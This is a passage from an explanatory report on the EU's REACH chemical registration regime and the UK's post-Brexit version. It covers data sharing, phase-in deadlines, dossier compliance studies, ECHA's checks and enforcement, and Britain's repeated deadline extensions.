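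REACH included rules to stop owners from withholding data to gain an advantage over other registrants. An owner who refused to share an animal study, or to prove its cost, could not register until they complied, while the other members could register without the study. If the study was already in a registered dossier, ECHA could let the other members refer to it, and the owner could then claim those members' share of the cost in a national court.

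Companies also filed jointly. A "lead registrant" submitted the classification, study summaries and any test proposals for the group. Each company then submitted its own identity, production details and uses. A company could submit its studies separately if joint filing was disproportionately expensive, would reveal sensitive commercial information, or would commit it to data it disagreed with, but it had to explain why.

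In a plan to help smaller firms before the final deadline, ECHA (2015) acknowledged that cost sharing had "proven to be prone to conflicts" and thought small and medium-sized companies were paying a disproportionate amount. The staggered deadlines probably contributed to this. Large producers generally registered first, so they had often commissioned the studies and settled the terms before smaller firms needed access. A small firm facing a deadline and a single seller of the data had little bargaining power, despite its legal right to a fair price. In January 2016 the Commission adopted a separate regulation on joint submission and data sharing. Some companies still had trouble in 2018, when ECHA accepted eight of the 16 applications for special treatment it received from firms that depended on a lead registrant.

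### One importer, two possible deadlines

A firm imports 150 tonnes a year of a substance used to make adhesives. The substance is on the pre-1981 inventory and has no hazard classification. The firm pre-registers it in the autumn of 2008, giving the tonnage band as 100 to 1,000 tonnes and the deadline as 31 May 2013, and then continues to import it.

In 2009 the importer joins the forum for the substance. Another member makes 2,000 tonnes a year and has to register by 30 November 2010, so that company becomes the lead registrant and arranges the missing tests. The importer has two and a half years after that deadline to agree its share of the cost.

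The importer files in May 2013. It relies on the lead registrant's study summaries, adds its own details and uses, and pays a fee. At 150 tonnes, its dossier must contain the results required of everyone above 10 tonnes, but it only has to propose the longer animal studies that start to apply at 100 tonnes. ECHA examines the proposals before anyone runs the tests, so a dossier can be complete while important results are still years away. The importer must also have a chemical safety report, which can end with the hazard assessment if that finds no dangerous properties.

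ECHA next checks that all the required parts are present, without judging their quality. Because the firm filed in the last two months before the deadline, ECHA has until the end of August to finish the check, and the firm can keep importing in the meantime. If nothing is missing, the firm receives a registration number. If it had not filed, it would have had to stop importing on 1 June.

Suppose instead that the substance is a known carcinogen. The firm then loses its extra two and a half years and must register by 30 November 2010, the same deadline as the manufacturer with 2,000 tonnes. The test requirements stay the same because they depend on tonnage. But the safety report must also estimate how much workers, consumers and the environment are exposed in each identified use, and describe how to control the risk.

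If the firm imported only 5 tonnes a year, the classification would bring its deadline forward by seven and a half years, from 2018 to 2010. But the firm would not need a safety report, because that duty starts at 10 tonnes even for a carcinogen. In its 2013 review, the Commission considered extending the duty to low-volume carcinogens but decided that it knew too little about the effects on innovation and competitiveness to propose the change (European Commission, *Commission Staff Working Document*, 2018).

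### How many substances companies registered

Companies submitted 20,723 dossiers by the 2010 deadline. ECHA gave registration numbers to 20,175 of them, covering 3,483 existing substances (ECHA 2011). The 2013 deadline produced 9,030 complete registrations, and the Commission judged that companies had largely met it.

The final deadline brought in the most dossiers. Companies submitted 33,363, of which 32,515 were complete by the end of August 2018. These covered 10,708 substances, 7,462 of which had not been registered before. Larger suppliers had already registered the other 30% or so, which suggests that many small firms were joining an existing dossier instead of building their own. ECHA also accepted 576 of 672 applications for special treatment, nearly all from companies whose test results were not ready.

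Companies also registered between the deadlines, so the totals are higher. 3E (2018), a compliance firm, reports that by June 2018 13,620 companies had submitted 88,319 registrations for 21,551 substances. Before REACH took effect, ECHA had projected about 30,000 substances, more than 8,000 above the registered total.

### Where the other 8,000 went

In ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018), Christel Musset, then ECHA's director of registration, gave two explanations for the shortfall. The forecast was about 15 years old and described the market of that time. Companies had also reviewed their product ranges and decided that some substances were not worth the cost of registering.

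Marko Susnik, an adviser to UEAPME, a European association of small businesses, disagreed. According to the Food Packaging Forum, he found it hard to believe that the market had changed so much and concluded that companies that should have registered had not.

Age alone cannot explain why the forecast was too high, because ECHA's more recent forecasts were also too high. In January 2015 it expected up to 70,000 registrations for the final deadline and received less than half that number. It also reportedly expected that deadline to add 25,000 previously unregistered substances. But that figure looks like the old 30,000 minus the earlier registrations, in which case ECHA had repeated the original mistake without using any new information about the market.

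There is better evidence that companies changed their plans. In April 2010, a few months before the first deadline, a survey collected the names of substances that companies intended to register. According to ECHA (2011), companies had not registered about 1,500 of these, or 30%, when the deadline passed. The agency, trade associations and national authorities found an explanation for more than 1,200, but could not trace the rest because nobody replied. If companies did not make 30% of the registrations they were planning only months earlier, a similar share of the registrations in a 15-year-old forecast could easily never have been made, without anyone breaking the law.

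Susnik's suspicion also has some support. In 2008, 82% of the companies that pre-registered described themselves as small or medium-sized. At the 2018 deadline, which covered the smallest volumes, such firms made up only a quarter of the companies that completed a registration. Many of the smaller firms that pre-registered no doubt did so as a precaution and later bought from a registered supplier, but some may have carried on without registering. Inspections in 2024 found breaches of the registration rules for 7% of substances imported on their own and 32% of those imported in mixtures, according to a summary by Chemycal. A paint importer has to register the solvents in the paint, but may not realise this or even know which solvents it contains. Inspectors do not usually choose companies at random, so these percentages may not hold for the whole market.

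Even widespread evasion would not necessarily leave many substances off the register. A substance is missing only if every company that sells it has failed to register it, and most common chemicals have many suppliers. Evasion could leave gaps mainly among specialised substances with one or two sellers. The most likely explanation is therefore that the original forecast was too high and companies dropped many marginal products, with an unknown number of substances still on sale illegally. The total of 21,551 cannot be used to distinguish withdrawn substances from those sold illegally. The difference matters because new exposure from a company's sales ends once it withdraws a substance and stocks run out, whereas an unregistered substance still on sale exposes people while the authorities hold no dossier on it.

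### What remained after the phase-in

The transitional scheme did not end completely in 2018, because several rules for existing substances had no clear end date. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1692* (2019) ended the validity of all pre-registrations and the three-year averaging of volumes on 31 December 2019. Since then, companies registering an existing substance for the first time have had to ask ECHA whether anyone has already registered it, as they would for a new one. The European Commission's stated aim was to treat sellers of existing and new substances equally. Companies must still share data, though the forums no longer have a formal role.

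REACH kept one important difference between new and existing substances. A company registering a new substance at 1 to 10 tonnes a year must provide basic data, including toxicity data. For an existing substance in the same band, it may need to provide only physical and chemical properties, such as melting point and flammability, and any other relevant information it already has. This reduced requirement does not apply to substances predicted, by models or other evidence, to be carcinogenic or similarly dangerous, or to those that are probably hazardous and widely dispersed in use, for instance in consumer products. But these predictions require some information, and existing substances in this band are often the ones about which least is known.

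The 2019 regulation kept this concession with no end date. The Commission reasoned that a company joining a registration later should face the same requirements as companies that had registered on time. That is fair between companies selling the same substance, but it leaves a permanent exemption in a law designed to phase in existing substances. Two chemicals sold in the same small quantity can still have different data requirements because one was on a list drawn up before September 1981.

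Registrations have no expiry date either, and the EU has since abandoned a plan to introduce one. A company must update its dossier on its own initiative when it moves into another tonnage band, identifies a new use or learns of new risks. Otherwise, REACH sets no date by which the company must review it.

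## What the submitted dossiers contained and who checked them

A registration number was no evidence that the studies in a dossier were good enough. ECHA has still not checked this for about three-quarters of dossiers.

### Two checks

ECHA first checks each dossier for completeness. Software tests whether each required field has an entry, and staff look at some dossiers by hand. According to ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the agency received 13,978 new and updated dossiers in 2025 and examined 31% of them manually. It asked companies for missing material 639 times. It issued 13,600 positive decisions and 151 negative ones, so about 1% were negative.

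The compliance check comes later, if at all. ECHA staff completed 190 full checks in 2025. Companies selling the same substance file jointly, so one check can cover several dossiers. The 190 checks covered more than 1,170 dossiers, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026).

Suppose a company sells 1,500 tonnes of a solvent a year. At that volume, REACH originally required a study of fertility across two generations of animals, among other tests. But REACH also tells companies to avoid animal tests when other information will do, so a dossier may contain a *waiver*, a stated reason for leaving a test out. If the company writes that the solvent showed little toxicity in its other studies, the field is filled and the dossier passes the completeness check. The waiver would probably fail a compliance check, because low toxicity in other studies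 is enough only if the company also deals with exposure. *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015) looked closely at a small set of dossiers and found that companies often used this argument and usually left out exposure.

Companies can also borrow results from a similar substance, a method called *read-across*. To do this properly, a company must cite a sound study of the other substance and explain why the two should behave alike, for instance because they break down into the same products. A dossier that names a similar substance without explaining the similarity can still look complete.

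Another common fault is testing the wrong material. For example, a laboratory may have tested a highly purified sample while the company sells a cruder product whose impurities have their own effects. Software that only checks whether a field has been filled in cannot detect any of these faults. A rule that only required AI providers to fill in a form would probably have the same weakness, though this is an inference from chemical registration.

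### The German screening

Springer and colleagues at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment did the study for the national environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. They began with 1,932 dossiers on existing substances in the band above 1,000 tonnes, all registered by the first deadline, and examined them as they stood in March 2014. They set aside 118, nearly all of which treated chemicals as a group, and evaluated the other 1,814.

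The study covered eight requirements. Three concerned human health: damage to genes, the effects of repeated doses, and harm to fertility or the unborn child. The other five were breakdown by living organisms, breakdown by other processes, build-up in organisms, toxicity to wildlife, and environmental exposure. The Umweltbundesamt counts seven in its press release, apparently because it treats the two kinds of breakdown as one.

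For each requirement, the researchers answered a fixed series of questions and marked the data compliant, non-compliant or "complex", meaning they could not decide without closer analysis, usually because the company had used a waiver or a substitute for the standard test. A dossier failed if its data for even one requirement were non-compliant.

By this method, 58% of the dossiers failed at least one requirement, and the Umweltbundesamt reports that 27% failed two or more. Another 42% remained unresolved, and only one dossier met every requirement.

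That last result is weak evidence because the method sent most waivers and substitutes to the unresolved group, and the typical unresolved dossier had five or six open requirements. A company could have used lawful alternatives throughout and still had no chance of a clean result.

The 58% also depends heavily on the number of requirements. If each of eight requirements failed independently in 10% of dossiers, 57% of dossiers would fail at least one. The real rates ranged from 3% to 28%, with the highest for genetic damage. Springer and colleagues suspected that companies had misread the rules there, because the results of earlier tests determine which later tests a company must run. They acknowledged that failing a dossier for a single fault was very conservative, but defended it because companies sold these chemicals in the largest quantities.

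Some of the faults were still serious. In 15% of the dossiers, the substance had a hazard classification but the company had not assessed how much of it reached the environment. Among the failures on human health, 26% to 33% involved a test material that did not match the registered substance. Another 19% to 27% involved studies with no reference to an accepted test guideline, although some may have been sound older studies that the company had labelled badly.

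The researchers also compared their health results with ECHA's formal decisions on 31 of the same substances. ECHA had mostly asked for 90-day toxicity studies and for tests of developmental harm in a second species. The two roughly agreed, which is some evidence that the quick method was finding real gaps.

### Waivers, substitutes and smaller volumes

The institute then examined the waivers and substitutes in the same 1,814 dossiers. In *REACH Compliance*, Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017) found that, depending on the requirement, 12% to 61% of the data were non-compliant and 19% to 56% were compliant. The rest remained undecided. Many companies had used read-across or computer predictions without documenting them adequately.

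They also drew a random sample of dossiers to see what laboratories had tested. Excluding declared read-across, the test material matched the registered substance in 66% of the main studies and did not match in 28%. They could not tell in the remaining 6%. Some of the mismatches may have been read-across that the company had not labeled.

A related problem affected joint registrations, in which a group of companies relies on one member's data. Sharing data this way only makes sense if all the members sell the same substance. Among substances with a single main constituent, 98% of members had joined the right group. For substances with several main constituents, only 57% had, while 24% had either joined the wrong group or not shown adequately that they belonged. A small importer could therefore have paid its share of the costs in good faith for studies of a different substance.

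The third round covered the band from 100 to 1,000 tonnes. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, screened 2,053 dossiers against the same eight kinds of requirement, except that they split reproductive harm in two and counted environmental exposure separately. On average, 24% of the data entries were compliant, 8% were non-compliant and 67% were unresolved. They then examined the waivers and substitutes in 500 of the dossiers, chosen at random. The compliant share rose to 45% and the non-compliant share to 24%, leaving 31% unresolved.

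When the researchers examined the unresolved entries more closely, they found somewhat more acceptable than deficient, but the share of known failures tripled. The unresolved 42% in the first study was therefore probably a mixture of good and bad dossiers.

Read-across arguments met the formal conditions in 61% of cases on average and did not meet them in 17%. Arguments that combined several weaker pieces of evidence met the conditions in only 28% of cases. The researchers did not test the scientific merit of these arguments, so a full review might have rejected more of them.

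### The industry's reply

VCI (2015), the German chemical industry's association, called the criticism largely unjustified. It said companies had prepared their dossiers for 2010, when ECHA was still developing its guidance and software, but the researchers had judged them by the versions in force in 2014. ECHA had meanwhile tightened some requirements and replaced free-text boxes with standard fields, which could be empty in an older dossier even if the information was elsewhere in it. VCI also objected that dossiers had been denied a "compliant" mark because companies had followed the instruction to avoid animal tests. It thought experts should have read the dossiers, and ECHA alone should judge them so that companies faced a single standard.

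VCI's objection about animal tests is valid for the finding that only one dossier was compliant. It weakens the 58% figure less, because the method put most lawful alternatives to animal tests in the unresolved group, although VCI complained that the method had often marked them as failing too. Later rounds assessed these alternatives, and a substantial share still did not meet the requirements.

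The complaint about changing guidance is harder to dismiss. Springer and colleagues did not separate mistakes of form from missing information, so nobody can say how many of the failures were clerical. But companies had more than three years after the deadline to update their dossiers. VCI explained that companies updated safety information at once but usually left format changes until they had new findings to add. That would explain some empty fields, but not a study of the wrong substance.

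### ECHA's own checks

ECHA also found 69% of the dossiers it evaluated from 2010 non-compliant. However, ECHA often selects dossiers because it suspects that something is missing, so this rate is probably higher than the rate for all dossiers from that year. In 2025, for instance, it examined 13 dossiers from companies that had left a joint registration to file on their own, and almost all of the dossiers failed. That result is a good reason to examine such companies, but it is little evidence about the companies that stayed in joint registrations.

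The various failure rates therefore measure different things.

| Source | Dossiers examined | What the percentage counts | Non-compliant | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | 1,814, above 1,000 tonnes | Dossiers with at least one failure | 58% | 42% |
| Oertel and colleagues, 2017 | The same 1,814 | Data entries, by requirement | 12–61% | 12–61% |
| Oertel and colleagues, 2020 | 500, from 100 to 1,000 tonnes | Data entries, on average | 24% | 31% |
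| ECHA | 2010 dossiers chosen for evaluation | Dossiers with at least one failure | 69% | Not a category |

The fall from 58% to 24% does not show that dossiers for smaller volumes were better, because the first figure counts whole dossiers and the second counts individual entries. In the third round, 46% of dossiers failed on toxicity to wildlife, so at least 46% failed somewhere, and more did unless all the other failures occurred in those same dossiers. ECHA's percentage also comes from a different procedure, in which staff can question the science as well as the form.

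REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. Maria Krautzberger, then president of the Umweltbundesamt, argued in response to the German results that the agency needed more resources to examine registrations. In 2020 the Commission raised the minimum to 20%. By the end of 2025 ECHA had checked 16,100 registrations, or 23.5% of the total. It had checked about 34% of those above 100 tonnes, so the share for smaller volumes must be below 23.5%. According to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, Britain, which has run its own system since Brexit, completed 13 checks in 2025 because most of its carried-over dossiers still contain little data.

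ECHA's announcements differ on how many substances these checks have covered. National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025) gives 3,200 substances up to the end of 2024. ChemRadar's summary of the statement a year later gives 2,380, although a running total cannot fall. The lower number most likely includes only substances above 100 tonnes that companies had registered before 2019. According to the same statement, ECHA had checked more than 30% of that group. That percentage makes sense only for the smaller group, because 2,380 is just 11% of the 21,551 substances registered by mid-2018.

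The higher number is the better guide to overall coverage. It amounts to roughly 15% of registered substances. The share of dossiers is well above that, at 23%, because one check on a popular chemical can cover many companies' dossiers.

ECHA is also doing fewer checks. It carried out 313 in 2024, covering almost 2,000 registrations, and 214 in 2025, covering nearly 1,200. Of the 2025 checks, 24 were limited to particular points. ECHA says it missed some of its 2025 evaluation targets because of changes in its teams' capacity and computer problems.

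### Companies that did not supply the data

When ECHA orders a company to fill a gap, it checks after the deadline whether the company has done so. In 2024 it finished these checks for 241 substances. Companies had provided the requested information in about 70% of cases, and ECHA referred the other 30% to national authorities for enforcement. The split was about the same in 2025.

Companies in that 30% keep their registrations. In a paper summarised in Chemycal's *Revocation of the REACH Registration Decisions*, ECHA told member states that the law does not let it revoke a company's registration for ignoring a final decision. ECHA invalidated or revoked 206 registrations in 2025, but it does this in other circumstances, such as when the company no longer exists.

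German law, for example, allows up to two years in prison for a false or incomplete entry in a dossier, and VCI cited this as proof that existing penalties were sufficient. But a maximum penalty doesn't show how often prosecutors seek it. Once a company has its registration number, it can keep selling even if its dossier is missing data, until a national authority acts, much as American companies could under the original TSCA.

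The missing data often matter. According to ChemRadar, after companies supplied the information in 2025, ECHA referred more than 15% of cases to national authorities and advised them to consider further controls on the substance. The share would be lower in a random sample, because ECHA had picked these substances partly out of concern about them. But in the referred cases, the gap in the dossier had been delaying a decision about a possible danger.

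### Late updates and unregistered imports

A dossier can also become inadequate after a company files it, because uses change and new studies appear. ECHA published a five-year review of REACH in June 2026, and its announcement, reproduced in Certifico's *Report on the operation of REACH and CLP 2026* (2026), lists poor data and late updates among the main obstacles to assessing chemicals. Companies sent about 45,000 updates between 2021 and 2025, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026). But Hammon's *Ongoing Dossier Updates Seen As Big REACH For Industry* describes a study for ECHA which found that some companies did not know they had to update their dossiers, while others were unsure who was responsible or lacked the resources.

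In its account of the review, the EU Chemicals Platform, an EU website for the industry, reports that dossiers have improved, though many substances still await a full evaluation. ChemRadar is more critical, citing substantial non-compliance in many dossiers, a backlog in follow-up work, and a severe lack of toxicity data on nanoforms, versions of a substance made up of extremely small particles. Both accounts can be true because ECHA concentrates on dossiers that look deficient, so its failure rates cannot show whether the average dossier is improving.

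These figures leave out companies that never registered. The best recent evidence about them comes from the 2024 import inspections, which found that about a third of the targeted substances in mixtures lacked a required registration. Inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026). They also found that 16% of the substances they examined that were subject to EU restrictions broke the rules. The goods ranged from industrial mixtures to jewellery and toys, according to 3E's *Concerning REACH Violations* (2026).

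The inspections point to missing dossiers, a problem that better dossier checks would not fix because ECHA can only evaluate dossiers that exist. ChemRadar reports that 81% of registrations now come from importers and the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers.

### What registration made possible

Despite these faults, European officials know far more about existing chemicals than they did before REACH. The earlier EU programme had put only 141 substances on its priority lists by 2000. Between 2021 and 2025, ECHA checked more than 10,000 dossiers and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 further pieces of information. In nearly three decades, the EPA had issued test rules for 185 existing chemicals. The comparison is loose, because some of ECHA's demands were for better explanations rather than new tests. But unlike the EPA, ECHA did not have to justify each request with evidence of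 risk or exposure.

Officials have also used the data to decide what to regulate. The EU added or revised binding hazard classifications for 202 substances in those five years, and 63 of these were in the strongest categories for cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm. It also named 44 more substances of very high concern. Not all of these decisions were due to registration, since some of the classified substances were pesticides, which have their own data rules.

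A clearer example is ECHA's review of 119 substances that companies either newly registered above 100 tonnes or moved into that range in 2024. ECHA found that 18 might need a binding classification or a restriction. The others needed no such action for the time being, which is useful to know because an agency can fully examine only a couple of hundred substances a year. Outsiders can also use the data ECHA publishes, for example to choose between two solvents.

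### The abandoned revision

The Commission announced a revision of REACH in October 2020, partly to improve dossier compliance and import controls. The plans later included a ten-year limit on registrations and a power to revoke them.

An expiry date would have made every company revisit its dossier, including companies that did not know they had to update it. Revocation would have given ECHA a way to respond in the 30% of cases where companies did not supply the data. Without either measure, a company has less incentive to provide good data after it registers than before.

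The Commission postponed the proposal repeatedly. In October 2025 the heads of EU governments were still calling for a revision to make the chemical industry more competitive, and ministers meeting in December repeated the call. In April 2026 the Commission announced that it would not pursue the revision during its current term.

The Council's paper sets out the case for stopping. Chemical companies were struggling with high energy and raw material costs and with foreign competitors, some of which did not follow EU rules. They wanted stable rules before they invested. Reopening the law would have meant long negotiations with an uncertain outcome.

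This is a reasonable argument against a ten-year limit, which would have burdened careful companies as well as careless ones. The limit would also have created a great deal of work for ECHA, whose figures imply a total of about 68,500 dossiers. Nearly 7,000 would have come up for renewal in an average year. ECHA could probably have managed that at the completeness stage, where it already handles about 14,000 submissions a year. But that is almost six times the number of dossiers its compliance checks covered in 2025, and without more checks many companies could have renewed a poor dossier by resubmitting it.

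The argument is much weaker against revocation. A company that answered ECHA's decisions would have had little to fear from revocation, and might have gained if a competitor that had saved money on testing lost its registration. VCI itself said in 2015 that tolerating deliberately incomplete dossiers would distort competition, although it thought the existing penalties were enough. Foreign competitors that ignore the rules are also a reason for stronger enforcement. The difficulty was political, because the Commission could not propose revocation without opening the rest of REACH to amendment.

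The Commission now intends to simplify REACH through technical changes that it can adopt with a committee of national representatives, and to strengthen enforcement against imports. Such changes can make a difference, since the Commission used this kind of procedure to raise the minimum share of dossiers checked for compliance to 20%. The Council's paper suggests using it to update the data requirements for newly defined hazards and to digitise safety data sheets. A general expiry date or a new ground for revocation, though, would probably need a full amendment of the law.

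## Deadlines that moved and deadlines that held

The EU kept to all three of its registration deadlines for existing chemicals. When Britain left the EU, it copied REACH into its own law, including the rule that a company may not sell a chemical without registering it. But British governments have postponed their deadlines three times. Companies originally had until October 2021 to supply the data on existing chemicals, and some now have until October 2031.

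### Registrations without data

UK REACH replaced the EU regulation in Great Britain at the end of 2020, while Northern Ireland stayed in the EU system. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, took on ECHA's work. About 20,000 substances on the British market already had EU registrations, according to the environment department Defra's *Summary of responses and government response* (2026), but HSE did not receive the data behind them.

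To keep these substances on sale, the government carried over British companies' registrations automatically and free of charge. According to HSE's *Recognising your EU REACH registrations under UK REACH (grandfathering)*, the companies then had until 30 April 2021 to send proof of the EU registration, their own details, the identity of the substance and some information on how they made and used it. They could supply the test results later. HSE suggested that companies whose rights to the data had changed because of Brexit could remove the test sections from their dossiers before uploading them.

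Many companies had this problem because they had registered jointly in the EU. A British firm might have owned the studies jointly with other companies or relied on a supplier's registration, so it did not necessarily have the right to reuse the data in another country.

Importers needed a separate arrangement. Suppose a British paint maker bought solvent from a German manufacturer that had registered it. Before Brexit the paint maker did not have to register the solvent, but afterwards it did, because it counted as an importer. It could delay registration if it notified HSE by 27 October 2021. HSE's *Notification of status as a GB-based downstream user or distributor* warns that a firm that did not notify might have to register in full, stop importing, or import less than one tonne a year.

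By November 2021 companies had supplied the initial information for 9,200 carried-over registrations, and importers had made 5,400 notifications, according to the National Audit Office's *Regulating after EU Exit* (2022). Defra later estimated that the two groups covered 22,400 different substances. HSE published a list of the carried-over substances in October 2021 but cautioned in its *UK REACH eBulletin* (2021) that it could not guarantee the list's accuracy. Britain now had a list much like the one ECHA had after pre-registration in 2008, even though companies had since given ECHA dossiers on most of the same substances.

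### Three extensions

The dates below come mainly from Defra's *Consultation on Extending the UK REACH Transitional Registration Submission Deadlines* (2025) and the latest amending law, *The REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026*. As in the EU, the first deadline also covers smaller volumes of the most hazardous substances.

| Year of decision | 1,000 tonnes or more, and most hazardous | 100 tonnes or more | 1 tonne or more | HSE must have checked 20% of dossiers by |
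|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | October 2021 | October 2021 | October 2021 | – |
| 2020 | October 2023 | October 2025 | October 2027 | 2023 and 2027 |
| 2023 | October 2026 | October 2028 | October 2030 | 2027, 2030 and 2035 |
| 2026 | October 2029 | October 2030 | October 2031 | 2030, 2032 and 2036 |

The government made the first change in 2020, before UK REACH had begun, when it replaced the single deadline with three staggered ones. Companies were worried about getting access to the EU data, and the industry estimated that repeating the tests could cost up to £800 million.

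In December 2021 Defra said it would look for a cheaper way to register the carried-over substances, which it came to call the alternative transitional registration model. Defra's *UK REACH* (2023), the impact assessment for the second extension, gives the time needed to design this model as the main reason for moving all three dates back three years. Defra expected to legislate for the model in 2024 at the earliest.

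The government consulted on the model between May and July 2024. A general election during the consultation brought in a new government, which reassessed its whole approach to chemicals. It published its decision on the model on 30 March 2026, less than seven months before the first deadline, and still had to turn the decision into law. It therefore moved the deadlines a third time, in regulations that took effect on 6 August 2026.

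This last extension gave companies with the largest volumes and the most hazardous substances three more years, and those with the smallest volumes one. HSE will still receive the data on the most hazardous substances first, but eight years later than the government planned in 2019. The gap between the first and last groups' deadlines shrank from four years to two.

The deadlines for HSE's checks moved as well, because HSE cannot check dossiers it has not received. In 2026 the government moved each check deadline back by as much as the matching data deadline. HSE now has until October 2036, almost sixteen years after UK REACH began, to complete its minimum share of checks on the smallest volumes.

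### What HSE could check

In the meantime, HSE has concentrated its compliance checks on substances that had no EU registration before 2021, because their makers had to supply full data from the start. It received 116 registrations for such substances between 2021 and 2025, checked 51 of them (44%), and asked for more data in 11 cases. The share checked was similar a year earlier, when HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2024 (Article 54 reporting)* reported 38 checks on 82 registrations.

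HSE checked 51 of the 116 new registrations, well above the 20% that the law will eventually require, so it has not neglected the dossiers it can check. But there are very few of these compared with the 9,200 registrations that companies had carried over by late 2021, excluding importers' notifications. New substances also tend to start at low volumes. Of the 116 registrations, 83 were for less than 10 tonnes a year, and HSE made 40 of its 51 checks in that group. Only 12 were for 100 tonnes or more, and it checked three of those. The EU's rules had produced the same imbalance before REACH.

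HSE can also investigate a single substance in depth, whether or not it has a full dossier. Officials told the National Audit Office that the missing data would not stop them from evaluating or restricting particular chemicals. After an evaluation that began in 2023, HSE started preparing a proposal to classify one industrial chemical as a possible danger to fertility. But it began no evaluations in 2021–22 or in 2025. Its evaluation of a group of chlorinated waxes, which it put on its work plan in 2022, had only reached a draft request for data by the end of 2025.

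Officials have to suspect a substance before they investigate it, so the missing dossiers may do the most harm by making it harder to choose which substances to investigate. Defra accepted in 2023 that the delay could affect how HSE set its priorities.

Earlier deadlines would not have solved everything, because HSE was short of trained staff. Its chemicals division grew from about 243 full-time staff in September 2020 to 355 in March 2022, but staff spent a quarter of their time in 2021–22 on training. HSE estimated that a recruit could take five years to become fully competent. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2022) reports that Meg Hillier, who chaired Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, described Britain's food and chemicals regulators as "fumbling around in the dark". Even if the full dossiers had arrived in 2021, HSE could have examined only a small share of them.

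### The case for more time

The main argument for delay is that companies would have to pay for information that already exists. Defra estimated in 2023 that registering the carried-over substances in full would cost £2 billion, or about £91,000 for each of 22,400 substances. It based this on the cost of EU registration, reduced by a third because British companies would mostly buy access to existing studies rather than commission new ones. The size of the reduction was a judgement. Defra asked companies what they expected to pay, but their answers were inconclusive, and it gave a range of £1.3 billion to £3.5 billion.

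Even at the bottom of the range, the spending would have produced very little new knowledge about the chemicals. When the EU began its phase-in, many of the studies did not yet exist, so a delay there would have postponed the discovery of hazards. In Britain, a delay mostly postpones when HSE gets its own copy of the evidence. Importers still receive safety data sheets from their EU suppliers, and HSE can read what ECHA publishes. A year's delay therefore probably does less harm in Britain than it would have done in the EU.

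A second argument for delay is that companies should not have to buy data that the government is about to stop requiring. This was a good reason not to enforce the 2023 and 2026 deadlines once they were close, but the government had created the problem by announcing new rules long before it could write them. By 2023 Defra thought it unlikely that many companies would start buying data in the next few months, and noted that it had already announced its plan to consult on later dates. Companies had good reason to wait, and the longer they waited, the harder it became for the government to keep the deadlines.

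The official cost-benefit figures also favour delay because they count a future cost as smaller than the same cost today. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's impact assessments, reports a net benefit of £83 million from the latest extension, mostly because companies would pay their registration costs later (RPC, 2026). At Defra's rate of 3.5% a year, a £100 bill postponed for three years counts as about £90, a gain of £10 even though the company eventually pays the full amount. Defra put no monetary value on receiving safety data later. By this method almost any postponement shows a net benefit, and a longer one usually shows a larger benefit. In 2023 the longer of Defra's two options showed a benefit of £170 million and the shorter £90 million, although Defra said that this was not why it chose the longer one.

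The committee rated the assessment fit for purpose. It also suggested that Defra consider how likely yet another extension was.

### Who wanted later dates, and who objected

Companies have generally asked for more time. In 2022 Defra favoured a schedule ending in 2028, so that HSE would get the data sooner. It then consulted, and its *Summary of responses and government response* (2022) reports that 82% of the 289 respondents preferred the schedule ending in 2030. Defra changed its mind, saying the extra time would help small firms and improve the quality of the data.

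Individual businesses sent 228 of the responses and non-governmental organisations sent five. Most respondents would have to meet the deadlines, so the 82% is weak evidence of what the wider public would have preferred. Some supporters of the shorter schedule warned that companies that didn't intend to register could use the extra years to keep selling. One firm opposed any extension because it owned data that others would have to buy.

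Environmental groups objected mainly because of the effect on exposure. Wildlife and Countryside Link (2026), a coalition of such groups, argued that the extensions had delayed the regulation of harmful chemicals. Defra replied that the latest extension left no regulatory gap, since companies must still label their products, supply safety data sheets and control hazardous substances at work. These duties help with known hazards but do much less about those a company has failed to recognise. Defra had acknowledged in its 2025 consultation that, until the deadlines, companies do not have to prove they know what dangers their substances pose, and that this could increase the risk to health and the environment.

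Parliament offered little resistance. Hansard's *Draft REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) records an 18-minute Commons committee debate on 8 June. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats supported the Labour government's extension, though the Liberal Democrats urged ministers to finish the new model faster. In the Lords a month later, a peer asked, "What is the endgame?", according to Westminster Brief (2026).

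### Less data as well as later data

The new model will also reduce what companies have to submit. In 2021 trade associations proposed a permanent exemption from full registration for the carried-over substances. HSE would have relied on public databases and asked companies for more data when it needed them. The government refused because, according to Defra's *UK REACH Alternative Transitional Registration Model (ATRm)* (2024), the exemption would have moved responsibility for safety from companies to the regulator and let importers from the EU continue without necessarily identifying their substances.

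Defra still adopted part of the idea. Under the new model, a company will report its conclusions about a substance's hazards without most of the supporting studies. HSE will be able to demand the studies later without first having to show that the substance may be dangerous, which the original TSCA required the EPA to do. To estimate costs, Defra assumed that HSE would demand studies for about 21 substances a year, though it said this was not a target.

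In 2024 Defra said companies could supply less hazard data in return for more information on how people in Britain used the chemicals and were exposed to them, which EU dossiers often lacked. Businesses objected to the cost, and Defra dropped the extra requirement in March 2026. The government expects the model to cut the cost of registration by about 70%.

Defra justified the change by saying it plans to follow EU decisions on chemicals unless it has a compelling reason not to. If Britain follows those decisions, HSE needs less data of its own. But Wildlife and Countryside Link argued that HSE could not credibly disagree with the EU without the underlying studies. Defra answered that HSE classifies hazards through a separate process that draws on a wide range of evidence. HSE may still have to obtain the relevant studies when it wants to disagree with the EU.

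The third extension may not be the last. The trade association for adhesives and sealants welcomed the new dates but still considers the ATRm model unworkable, according to Chemical Industry Journal's *BASA welcomes delayed REACH deadlines, but warns ATRm model still isn’t working* (2026). Ministers also still have to pass the law that puts the extension into effect.

### Pesticides and biocides

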